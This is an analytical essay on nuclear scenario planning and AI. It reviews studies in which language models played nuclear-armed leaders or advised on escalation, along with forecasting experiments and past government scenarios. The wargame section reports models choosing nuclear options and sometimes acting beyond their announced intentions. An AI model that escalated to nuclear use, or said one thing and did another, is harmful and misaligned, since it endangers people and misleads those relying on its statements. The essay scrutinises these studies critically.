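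Fifteen pairs can be at war or at peace in 32,768 combinations, but five events could produce only eight of the combinations that include a war. A laptop found them in about eight seconds. Polyscene has an advantage over a workshop in thoroughness, because it returns a story for every outcome its rules can reach, whereas the Institute's writers wrote no story for one corner of their grid, the world with little AI and weak norms.

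### Wars that did not happen

Abdelwahed and colleagues started the program from the news before 1 January 2021 and compared its stories with events up to 1 January 2026.

| Pairs at war at the end of the scenario | Wars that happened |
|---|---|
| Iran–Israel | Yes |
| Iran–United States | Yes |
| Iran–Ukraine | No |
| Iran–Ukraine and Iran–United States | Only Iran–United States |
| Iran–Israel and Iran–United States | Both |
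| Russia–United States | No |
| Iran–United States and Russia–United States | Only Iran–United States |
| Russia–Ukraine | Yes |

Together, the scenarios include all three wars that broke out among the six countries, and the ten pairs of countries that stay at peace in every scenario did not fight. But two of the five wars in the scenarios never happened, and half of the scenarios contain one of those two.

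Scenarios aren't predictions, so an imagined war that never happens is not an error, and one that does happen is not in itself a success. A program that put all 15 pairs at war would have included all three that later fought. The result is also less impressive than it looks, because the starting news had already marked seven pairs as tense or hostile, including those three. Five pairs picked at random from those seven would include all three 29 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for five picked from all 15.

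The match is also worse for whole outcomes than for single wars. Russia and Ukraine were at war continuously from February 2022, so whenever Iran fought Israel or the United States after that, at least two wars were under way. No scenario in the set combines the war in Ukraine with another war, because the limit of five events is too low. Only one of the eight outcomes, a war between Russia and Ukraine alone, ever occurred. Raising the limit to seven events increases the number of outcomes to 11 and adds one that combines the Russia–Ukraine and Iran–United States wars.

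Some scenarios also got the events leading to the outcome wrong. In the scenario for Ukraine, the Ukrainian government appeals to Iran for help against Russia, but in the real war Iran supplied Russia with drones. In the scenario where Iran and the United States fight alone, Iran strikes first, but in June 2025 the United States did. A scenario that reaches the correct ending through the wrong events is of limited use to planners looking for decision points.

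Abdelwahed and colleagues also chose the six countries after the wars had happened. India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, exchanged strikes in May 2025 but were not included. The researchers present the comparison as an illustration, not as a standalone test. A fairer test would fix the countries and rules now and compare the results with later events.

Polyscene cannot return an event that nobody has defined. In a second case study, on shipping, its Panama Canal scenarios could not include Maersk's switch to rail during the drought, because the rules contained no railway. Before it could generate a scenario with a false alarm over Taiwan, an analyst would have to define a sensor that mistakes sunlight for a launch and an officer who reports it as "probable". The program can find combinations of defined events that its users overlooked. A language model might suggest missing events for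 the solver to combine, but someone would still have to judge whether they could happen.

### Three models and 21 nuclear crises

Other researchers have language models act as the leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. One had more nuclear weapons and the other a larger army. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

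On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved simultaneously. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, described in words without numbers. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nine games had only a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won.

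In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached the level of limited nuclear use or higher. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower step that the game's accident rule raised to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
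| Reached limited nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Chose all-out nuclear war | Never | Once | Never |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Actions that matched announcements | 72% | 50% | 75% |

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when games had a deadline. It reached the level of nuclear use in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in all games with one. In one deadline game, its reasoning described the alternative to nuclear use as "certain strategic defeat". Claude's actions usually matched its announcements while the stakes were low, but often went further once the crisis turned nuclear. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different stories, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the plot.

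### What the rules rewarded

The 95 per cent figure covers every option from limited nuclear use upwards, including two threats to destroy cities, so a model could reach that level without firing a weapon. It is also a share of games, and the share of choices is much smaller. Payne lists 28 choices at that level that were followed by another turn, and the final turns of 21 games could add at most 42 more. At most 70 of about 650 choices, or 11 per cent, were therefore at that level.

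The rules also favoured escalation. The more aggressive side usually gained territory, so a model that made a concession was likely to lose territory. Victory depended on territory, and civilian deaths did not affect the score. Some of the instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, each government was told that it would probably survive if it struck first and faced annihilation if it hesitated. It is therefore not surprising that no model gave way.

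The same problem affects Payne's finding that nuclear threats rarely deterred. In *Shall we play a game?*, a plain-language account of the study, Payne (2026) writes that opponents stepped down only 25 per cent of the time after a model used tactical nuclear weapons. In the paper, that figure also covers milder nuclear moves, including an announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration. For nuclear use and above, the paper gives 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent in another. Deterrence mostly failed on any of these figures, but stepping down in the game usually meant losing territory.

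Accidents in the games could only escalate the conflict, as *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an online forum post, points out. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally moving one to three steps up the escalation ladder, and 86 per cent of games had at least one accident. Two of the three all-out wars depended on this accident rule, so their number reflects the chosen accident rate as much as GPT-5.2's behaviour. Real accidents can also stop an attack, for example when an order fails to arrive.

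*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which AI played two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. Payne's results had led League and Dawson to expect escalation. The two sides did carry out nuclear demonstrations, but they avoided war over several turns. League and Dawson then raised the stakes and gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons.

Payne's games do support the narrower conclusion that safety training did not stop these models from choosing nuclear options when the instructions described a desperate situation and the rules rewarded boldness. The games cannot show how often the same models would do so in a crisis where the consequences of nuclear war counted.

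### Can a model stand in for a president?

Researchers who want to use models to predict human decisions need to know how people play the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the responses of 107 national security experts with those of language models simulating such experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The responses were broadly similar, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices changed with the scenario. The models were also poor at representing different kinds of people, as describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

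That failure matters because the course of a crisis can depend on who is in office. A model that gives every leader a similar temperament would produce a narrower range of futures than a group of people who disagree. But the game had no nuclear options, so it cannot show whether models are more likely than people to use nuclear weapons. The experts were not heads of state, and the models are now old.

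*Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a newer approach, an exercise from the National Security Institute at George Mason University in which an AI played Russia in an Arctic crisis with NATO defence attachés. The game had five turns and covered about 24 hours. Afterwards, the attachés judged whether the AI's behaviour fitted Russian practice, as did Russia specialists who had not taken part. An opponent that experts find convincing may be good enough for training, but the experts and the AI may have learned about Moscow from the same books and could share the same mistakes. A harder test would have judges compare the AI's moves with those of a human playing Russia, without knowing which was which.

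Payne himself says that simulation is useful only if researchers calibrate it against human reasoning. An April 2026 article in War on the Rocks argues that his study adds little to the understanding of nuclear conflict under human control. Researchers can compare models with people on troop movements, sanctions and perhaps nuclear alerts. Calibration is hardest for the decision planners most want answers about, whether to launch a nuclear attack, because no leader has ordered one since August 1945. The evidence that models can predict this decision is therefore very weak.

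### Testing the advisers

When the aim is to learn how AI advisers behave, the model is itself the subject of study rather than a stand-in for a person. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne as saying that models are already advising human strategists, though he also told Axios, "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos."

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested such advice on a much larger scale. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 about escalation and 25 each about arms control, proliferation (whether a state should seek nuclear weapons) and non-proliferation (how strongly a state should act against another's programme). The researchers turned these into 9,514 questions by changing the country that receives the advice and adding sentences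 about the stakes. Eight American and Chinese models answered each question five times, with the options in random order.

Experts disagree about which answers are right, so instead of grading them, Jensen and colleagues measured how often each model chose each option, giving every scenario equal weight, and how often its five answers agreed. In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force.

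The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear force ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

These results are more consistent with Payne's than they appear from the headline figures. An average game in his study had about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it. The rest of the gap could come from the rewards for escalation, the deadlines, or an opponent who had already escalated.

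A model's behaviour in a crisis did not reliably predict its other advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose not to escalate 58 per cent of the time, more than any other model, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control 69 per cent of the time, second only to GLM at 72 per cent. The models hardly differed on proliferation, and almost every answer advised against seeking nuclear weapons.

Models also chose nuclear options more often when they advised North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when they advised the United States (about 10 per cent). Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. It may also depend on the test, because *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States. For three models, the rate rose by 4 to 8 percentage points when the question included added statements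 that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible.

The most useful finding for a government may be that the advice was unstable. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An official who asked only once could not know this. Consistent advice is not necessarily cautious, however, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

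On a small sample of questions, the researchers also let the models reject the listed options and write their own recommendation. The models did so in 40 of 136 answers. For 28 of the 40, at least one of the two specialists matched the proposal to the option the model had usually chosen before. The proposals mostly combined listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. This is only a small test of advice, but it gives little reason to expect that a model will propose an option that a group of experts has missed.

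Multiple-choice questions are very different from a real crisis, in which an adviser could ask for more information or suggest a private message to the other side. Jensen and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so they cannot say whether human advisers would be steadier or more cautious. A government would also have to repeat the tests on the system it planned to use, with its own instructions and documents.

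Even so, scenario writers can use these results to check their assumptions about machine advice. In Johnson's 85-minute war over Taiwan, the American system proposes a limited nuclear response. Jensen and colleagues' figures suggest that the models they tested would rarely propose one if asked a single question, but Payne's deadline games suggest that a model could be much more likely to do so when it is losing and a deadline is near. To make that step believable, a writer should say which system is giving the advice, what its operators told it, and whether anyone repeated the question to see if the answer changed.

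## Evidence from experiments and from past scenarios

Jensen and colleagues checked how consistent a model's advice was by asking it the same question five times. People are harder to test because an official cannot forget a scenario and start again, and the crisis it describes may be twenty years away or may never come. Researchers have still tried to measure whether working through scenarios improves judgement. Some old scenarios have also reached their target dates and can be compared with what happened.

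### Probabilities that add up to 158 per cent

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades measuring how well experts predict politics, also tested how scenarios affect their predictions. In experiments reported in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, political experts imagined various ways Canada might break up or Japan's economy might develop, and estimated how likely each outcome was before and after doing so. Exactly one outcome could happen, so the probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent. According to Econlib (2006), an economics website, they added up to about 100 per cent before the exercise, but afterwards the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 per cent.

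Tetlock's explanation is that each story was so vivid that experts found it hard to keep the other possibilities in mind, for example when they pictured Quebec leaving Canada, the Maritime provinces staying close to Ontario and Alberta exploring ties with the United States.

Dividing every figure by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100, but it would not restore the original probabilities if some stories had gained proportionally more than others. Suppose an expert starts with an 80 per cent chance that Canada stays together and gives 10, 6 and 4 per cent to three kinds of break-up. After the exercise, the figures are 85, 33, 24 and 16. Dividing them by 1.58 puts the chance of a break-up at 46 per cent, up from 20 per cent, without any new evidence about Canada.

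The exercise also made the experts less accurate, because it raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. This is weaker evidence than the total of 158 per cent, which would have been wrong whatever happened. The accuracy result comes from only two countries, and the outcome in one of them was close. Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by about one percentage point, so an expert could reasonably have taken a break-up seriously.

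Tetlock called experts who draw on many ideas "foxes" and those who explain most things with one theory "hedgehogs". Foxes usually predict better, but in these experiments the foxes who specialised in the country in question were the most affected by the scenarios, while hedgehogs dismissed the stranger ones. This should worry workshop organisers, because open-minded specialists are the people they most want to invite.

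### A warning that seems to help

Tetlock later helped test training that warned people about this error. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe an experiment in a forecasting contest sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. They randomly assigned forecasters, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to receive scenario training, probability training or no training. The scenario training, which took about 45 minutes, taught people to imagine more futures and draw decision trees, and warned them against giving competing outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent. The probability training taught people to start from base rates and average several estimates.

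The forecasters then answered real questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's leader before 2012. Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a completely wrong one. Someone who answers "50 per cent" to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

Scenario training improved accuracy modestly, and probability training improved it slightly more. Among people working alone, the average score in a question's first week, where lower is better, was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. In the middle two weeks, scenario training made no difference (0.40 with or without it), while probability training lowered the score to 0.36. The researchers kept only the probability training for the second year.

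People can therefore learn to think in scenarios without becoming less accurate. But the lesson on scenarios was short and included a warning, whereas Tetlock's experts had spent their time imagining detailed stories. The contest's questions also stayed open for an average of 102 days, so the result is only weak evidence about scenarios set decades ahead.

### Confidence, bias and choice

Other experiments measured confidence, and the early ones had conflicting results. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports a literature search that found only three experiments on whether scenario planning influences managers' judgement, all of which used students as participants.

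In a study Paul Schoemaker published in 1993, MBA students forecast figures such as a company's profit margin or market share and gave a range around each forecast. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios, which suggests that they had become less confident, but the study had no control group. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek had psychology undergraduates forecast figures such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population over five decades. Those who read one or more scenarios became more confident than a control group. The two groups of students may have reacted differently because Schoemaker's knew more about the topics they were forecasting.

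Whether either change is an improvement depends on how accurate the forecasts were to begin with. Wider ranges help someone whose "90 per cent" ranges contain the true figure only half the time, but they only make the forecasts less useful if the ranges already contain it nine times in ten.

For the third experiment, reported in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) tested 252 graduate management students. They found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. The students also rated the quality of their decisions higher with scenario planning than with traditional planning tools, but people may think better of a decision simply because they enjoyed making it.

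Phadnis and colleagues then ran three experiments with working experts, including owners of freight companies and government planners. Transport agencies wanted their advice on what to build over the next 30 years. In the first two experiments, each expert judged a list of investments, then read one scenario and spent a morning discussing it. They judged the list again at midday and a third time after hearing about all the scenarios in the afternoon.

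At an American seaport, the experts' average confidence in their recommendations hardly changed, from 81.1 per cent before the exercise to 81.4 per cent after it. But in 70 per cent of cases, the experts changed either their recommendation or their confidence in it. The average stayed steady because changes in confidence went in both directions and largely offset each other.

Whether experts at the port became more or less favourable to an investment depended on the scenario their group had used. When they changed a judgement after the morning session, they became more favourable 47 per cent of the time overall, but 63 per cent if their group had found the investment useful in its scenario. A planner who spends a morning working through the Institute for Security and Technology's AI Arms Race scenario might likewise come to favour whatever would help in it, however unlikely the scenario is.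 Experts who had been certain of a judgement beforehand changed it only 37 per cent of the time.

The third experiment comes closest to measuring decisions. At a federal transport agency, 27 experts chose how firmly to commit money to 13 kinds of infrastructure. The share of answers favouring the least flexible option, paying for specific projects, fell from 65 to 50 per cent. This gives some support to the claim that scenarios make planners keep their options open.

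None of the three experiments had a control group, because the agencies wanted to use everyone's advice. Some experts might have changed their minds after any day of discussion, or just from answering the same questions twice. The statistical test in the third experiment also treated the 351 answers as independent, although each person gave 13, so it overstated how certain the result was. Nobody will know for decades whether the new choices were better.

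*Overcoming strategic persistence* describes a business simulation that had a right answer, because players had to change their strategy to succeed. Imagining several futures helped them to switch, although the benefit depended on how well they had been doing. But scenarios led to worse decisions in a production-planning experiment. Participants who received a best case and a worst case along with past sales concentrated on whichever case matched the latest sales figure and discounted the other.

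The business game rewarded people for changing course, but in a nuclear crisis the right decision may be to keep to the plan, for example by waiting for a second sensor to confirm an alarm. None of these experiments involved nuclear officials or decisions under threat of attack.

### After the workshop

The think tank fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of more than 100 books and articles, found strong evidence that training and teamwork improve forecasts. It found little evidence for foresight, the group of methods that includes scenario planning. fp21 treats this as a reason for caution rather than for rejecting foresight, because practitioners have seldom evaluated it.

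Some of the cases it collects are discouraging. Twenty years after a 1997 scenario exercise on New Zealand's health system, participants recalled that people had discussed the scenarios briefly and then forgotten them. Researchers who studied foresight exercises in Dutch provinces and towns struggled to find any connection to later policy. The US Coast Guard did better, as some of its planning from a 1998 exercise helped it adapt quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It has repeated such exercises since 2003. Repetition may explain the difference, but three cases are too few to establish that.

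fp21 also reports that among 70 firms, those whose foresight work in 2008 matched their needs had average profitability of 16 per cent in 2015, compared with 10 per cent for firms that did somewhat too little or too much. Well-run firms may simply plan better and earn more. Forecasters have trouble getting attention too. A follow-up to a tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies found virtually no evidence that intelligence reports had used even the most accurate forecasts.

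### Four stories about 2020

The longest public record for checking official scenarios comes from the US National Intelligence Council, which published a report on the world's future roughly every four years from 1997 to 2021. The series is called *Global Trends*. Its 2004 edition told four stories about the world in 2020:

- In "Davos World", growth in China and India reshapes globalisation.
- In "Pax Americana", the United States still leads the international order.
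- In "A New Caliphate", a radical religious movement proclaims a caliph and challenges Western ideas.
- In "Cycle of Fear", the spread of dangerous weapons leads governments to adopt intrusive security measures.

By 2020, events had partly matched each of the four scenarios. China's economy had more than tripled. The United States still led its alliances in Europe and Asia. The Islamic State group had proclaimed a caliphate in 2014, though it had since lost nearly all its territory. North Korea had tested nuclear weapons, and many governments had expanded surveillance. Supporters could therefore claim that all four scenarios had succeeded, though critics could reply that none of the worlds they described had come about.

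Both would be right, which is why a set of differing futures is so hard to prove wrong. A scenario that doesn't come true doesn't count as an error, the scenarios aren't mutually exclusive, and their themes are broad enough to appear somewhere in 16 years. If each of the four themes had a 70 per cent chance of appearing regardless of the writers' skill, and the themes were independent, the chance of at least three "successes" would be about 65 per cent.

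A set of scenarios can still fail by leaving out an important event. None of the four stories centred on a financial crash or a pandemic, the two shocks that did most harm to the world economy between 2004 and 2020. The 2004 report did mention elsewhere that a pandemic could derail globalisation, but a reader who worked only with the scenarios would have missed it.

The 2017 edition included "Orbits", a story about AI and nuclear war. In it, India and Pakistan abandon a water treaty, bombs explode in New Delhi and both armies mobilise. AI systems that advise commanders then mistake signals meant to deter for signs of aggression, and the crisis ends with the first use of a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945.

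In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and suspended its water treaty with the country. In the fighting that followed in May, Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistani territory, according to Perry World House (2026), a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The fighting lasted days and neither side used a nuclear weapon. The story's opening resembles these events, but a writer in 2017 could easily have expected such a crisis, because attacks that India blamed on groups in Pakistan had already led to crises in 2001, 2008 and 2016. The story's prediction about AI was bolder, and there is no public evidence that AI played the role it described.

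The reports also contain ordinary forecasts, which are easier to score. The 2012 edition predicted that China would probably have the world's largest economy a few years before 2030. Even this forecast can't be scored without first defining "largest". At market exchange rates it now looks unlikely to come true, but by purchasing power China was already ahead by the late 2010s.

### A story with dates

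*AI 2027* is much easier to check. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it in April 2025. It follows AI development almost month by month, with two possible endings. In the story, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and most human abilities by the end of that year. It is closer to a forecast told as a story than to a scenario in the *Global Trends* sense.

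By November 2025, AI 2027's lead author, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, was giving a date of around 2030, with a great deal of uncertainty. The writers had said from the start that 2027 was close to their most likely single year and that their median dates were later, though some readers took the new date as an admission of failure. If 2027 had a 15 per cent chance and every other year had less, it would be the best single guess but would still have an 85 per cent chance of being wrong.

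Other forecasters have also made large revisions, often in the opposite direction. Sarma and colleagues report that between one large survey of AI researchers and the next, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. They also report that the wording of the question could shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

As of early December 2026, the decisive months of *AI 2027* were still to come, so nobody could yet say whether its ending was right. Its dates had already been useful, though, because they let readers see that Kokotajlo had changed his mind and ask why. If the National Intelligence Council had come to expect its "Cycle of Fear" scenario five years later than before, its readers might never have known. But a scenario this specific covers a narrower range of futures, and a government that prepared only for *AI 2027* could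 be ready at the wrong time or for the wrong future.

### The nuclear scenarios in December 2026

Geist and Lohn's workshops considered the world of 2040, and the Institute for Security and Technology's four worlds are set in 2030. Neither date has arrived, so events so far can show only which parts of the scenarios now look more or less likely.

One of RAND's four political scenarios began with the collapse of New START. The treaty expired in February 2026, which was easier to anticipate than it seems because its terms, when the workshops met in 2017, did not allow it to last any longer. The rest of that scenario, in which Russia gains a significant advantage, is set in the early 2030s. In another scenario, China reaches parity with the United States and Russia. China has been expanding its arsenal, and in July 2026 it tested a missile over the Pacific, only its third such test there since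 the 1980s, but it still has far fewer warheads than either country.

None of RAND's scenarios centred on a large war in Europe. Yet Perry World House names Russia's war in Ukraine, along with American concern about China's build-up, as a main obstacle to extending New START. RAND's organisers had assumed that politics would be easier to predict than AI, but they anticipated the treaty's end while missing one of the main reasons for it.

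The Institute's worlds are harder to compare with events. In November 2024 the United States and China agreed publicly that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call this a valuable first step that leaves much to do, and former American officials interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* also treat it as only a starting point. The statement fits three of the four worlds, but the Institute cannot be credited with anticipating it because it held its workshop five months later.

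In late 2025 a large majority at the United Nations backed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but the United States and Russia voted against it. In May 2026 the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, could not agree on a final document at their review conference, even after the chair cut the draft to the treaty's most basic principles.

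Evidence about the use of AI is also mixed. In June 2026 Scharre and Depp wrote that AI for nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence and office work. Such work had not stopped, and they mention using AI to protect nuclear command from cyberattack. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that three months later the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for AI that combines satellite, radar and other data to identify possible missile threats.

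| Event | Worlds it fits | Worlds it fits poorly |
|---|---|---|
| US–China statement, November 2024 | AI Stability Zone, Human-Controlled Stability, Asymmetric Instability | AI Arms Race |
| UN vote, late 2025 | AI Arms Race | AI Stability Zone |
| New START expires, February 2026 | AI Arms Race, Asymmetric Instability | AI Stability Zone |
| NPT review fails, May 2026 | AI Arms Race, Asymmetric Instability | AI Stability Zone |
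| Nuclear AI a low Pentagon priority, June 2026 | Human-Controlled Stability, Asymmetric Instability | AI Stability Zone, AI Arms Race |
| Pentagon plans AI for missile threats, September 2026 | AI Stability Zone, AI Arms Race | Human-Controlled Stability |

Every world has some evidence in its favour, and the table's entries are matters of judgement. New START and the NPT do not cover AI, and they count against the AI Stability Zone only because the Institute for Security and Technology wrote that its stability depends partly on "ongoing cooperation in other domains". Asymmetric Instability casts the United States as a responsible power whose efforts others undermine, so the American vote at the UN fits it badly. The AI Arms Race describes a world where governments have not "even discussed" controls, which, read literally, was already out of date when the Institute wrote it. Most readers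 would overlook the phrase, but reading a scenario that generously helps make it compatible with almost any event.

Adding up the rows would be a mistake, because both treaty failures stem from the same rivalries and are not independent evidence. The failed review was also unsurprising, since the previous two, in 2015 and 2022, had failed too. Suppose a review had a 90 per cent chance of failing if norms were weak and a 75 per cent chance if they were strong. Someone who had thought weak and strong norms equally likely should, after a failure, raise the chance of weak norms only from 50 to 55 per cent.

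The public record may fit best in the empty corner of the Institute's grid, with little AI and weak norms, but that record is thin. Asymmetric Instability depends on what Russia, Pakistan and North Korea are doing inside their nuclear command systems, and none of them publishes this. No country is publicly known to have had a near miss caused by AI like those in the Institute's stories.

Perry World House thinks armed forces absorb AI slowly enough that agreements reached now would still matter for years. If so, AI may not be embedded in nuclear command by 2030 as deeply as two of the worlds require. But the Pentagon has already used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in its operations in Iran, so adoption elsewhere in the armed forces has been faster.

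### Tests that would settle more

*The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues, 2023) argues for experiments, using scenario planning as its example. The most useful experiment would randomly assign officials who work on nuclear policy to three groups. One group would spend a day on scenarios, and a second would spend it discussing the same facts without stories. A third would take probability training, because that did best in the forecasting tournament.

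All three groups would then face a simulated crisis that none of them had seen. This would test the claim by supporters of preparation that scenarios help even when the real crisis differs from the story. Judges who did not know which training an official had received would record whether the official asked for a second source, noticed that a radar was missing or called the other side. The officials would also estimate the chances of several competing outcomes, so that researchers could check whether the totals exceeded 100 per cent. Repeating the exercise with another story six months later would show whether any benefit lasts.

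Such an experiment would need about 64 people in each of three groups, or 192 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between any two groups. That is more than one workshop holds, so organisers would have to combine several events. Trials with busy people are possible. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, ran four randomised trials within a survey of more than 6,000 American firms.

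To learn whether their scenarios anticipate events, scenario writers would have to state beforehand how likely each signpost is in each scenario. A good signpost is much more likely in some scenarios than in others. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for turning the principle of human control into practical safeguards, so one signpost might be a published agreement between the United States and China, before the end of 2028, on what human control requires.

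Suppose the writers gave that agreement a 60 per cent chance in a world with strong norms and 10 per cent in one with weak norms. Someone who initially thought the two worlds equally likely would give strong norms an 86 per cent chance if the agreement was reached and 31 per cent if it was not. A government would learn much more from either result than from another failed review conference.

Forecasts can be worth scoring decades after they were made. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about developments up to 2022. Specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons, but not on changes to national borders. The researchers also examined how the scores would change if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would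 have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and a nuclear war would have eliminated it, so one rare event can determine whether specialists appear more accurate, even after decades of predictions.

Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools of thought agree on bets in advance, with their reputations at stake. People who think norms keep nuclear-armed states stable could bet against people who think missile vulnerability matters more. They would have to agree on what would count against each side. For example, a crisis in which every government obeys a ban on AI in nuclear command, but one of them still moves to fire first, would count against those who credit norms.

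A set of scenarios has to be scored differently. In 2030, a panel that had never read the Institute's scenarios could list the ten developments since 2025 that mattered most to nuclear stability. Other judges would then count how many of the ten appear in the scenarios and how many appear in an ordinary trend briefing from the same year as the scenarios. If the briefing covered just as many, the scenarios would not have widened the range of events considered. This test requires that someone still be there to run it. In August 2025, the office that oversees American intelligence announced that it was closing the group responsible for *Global Trends*, whose last edition looks ahead to 2040.
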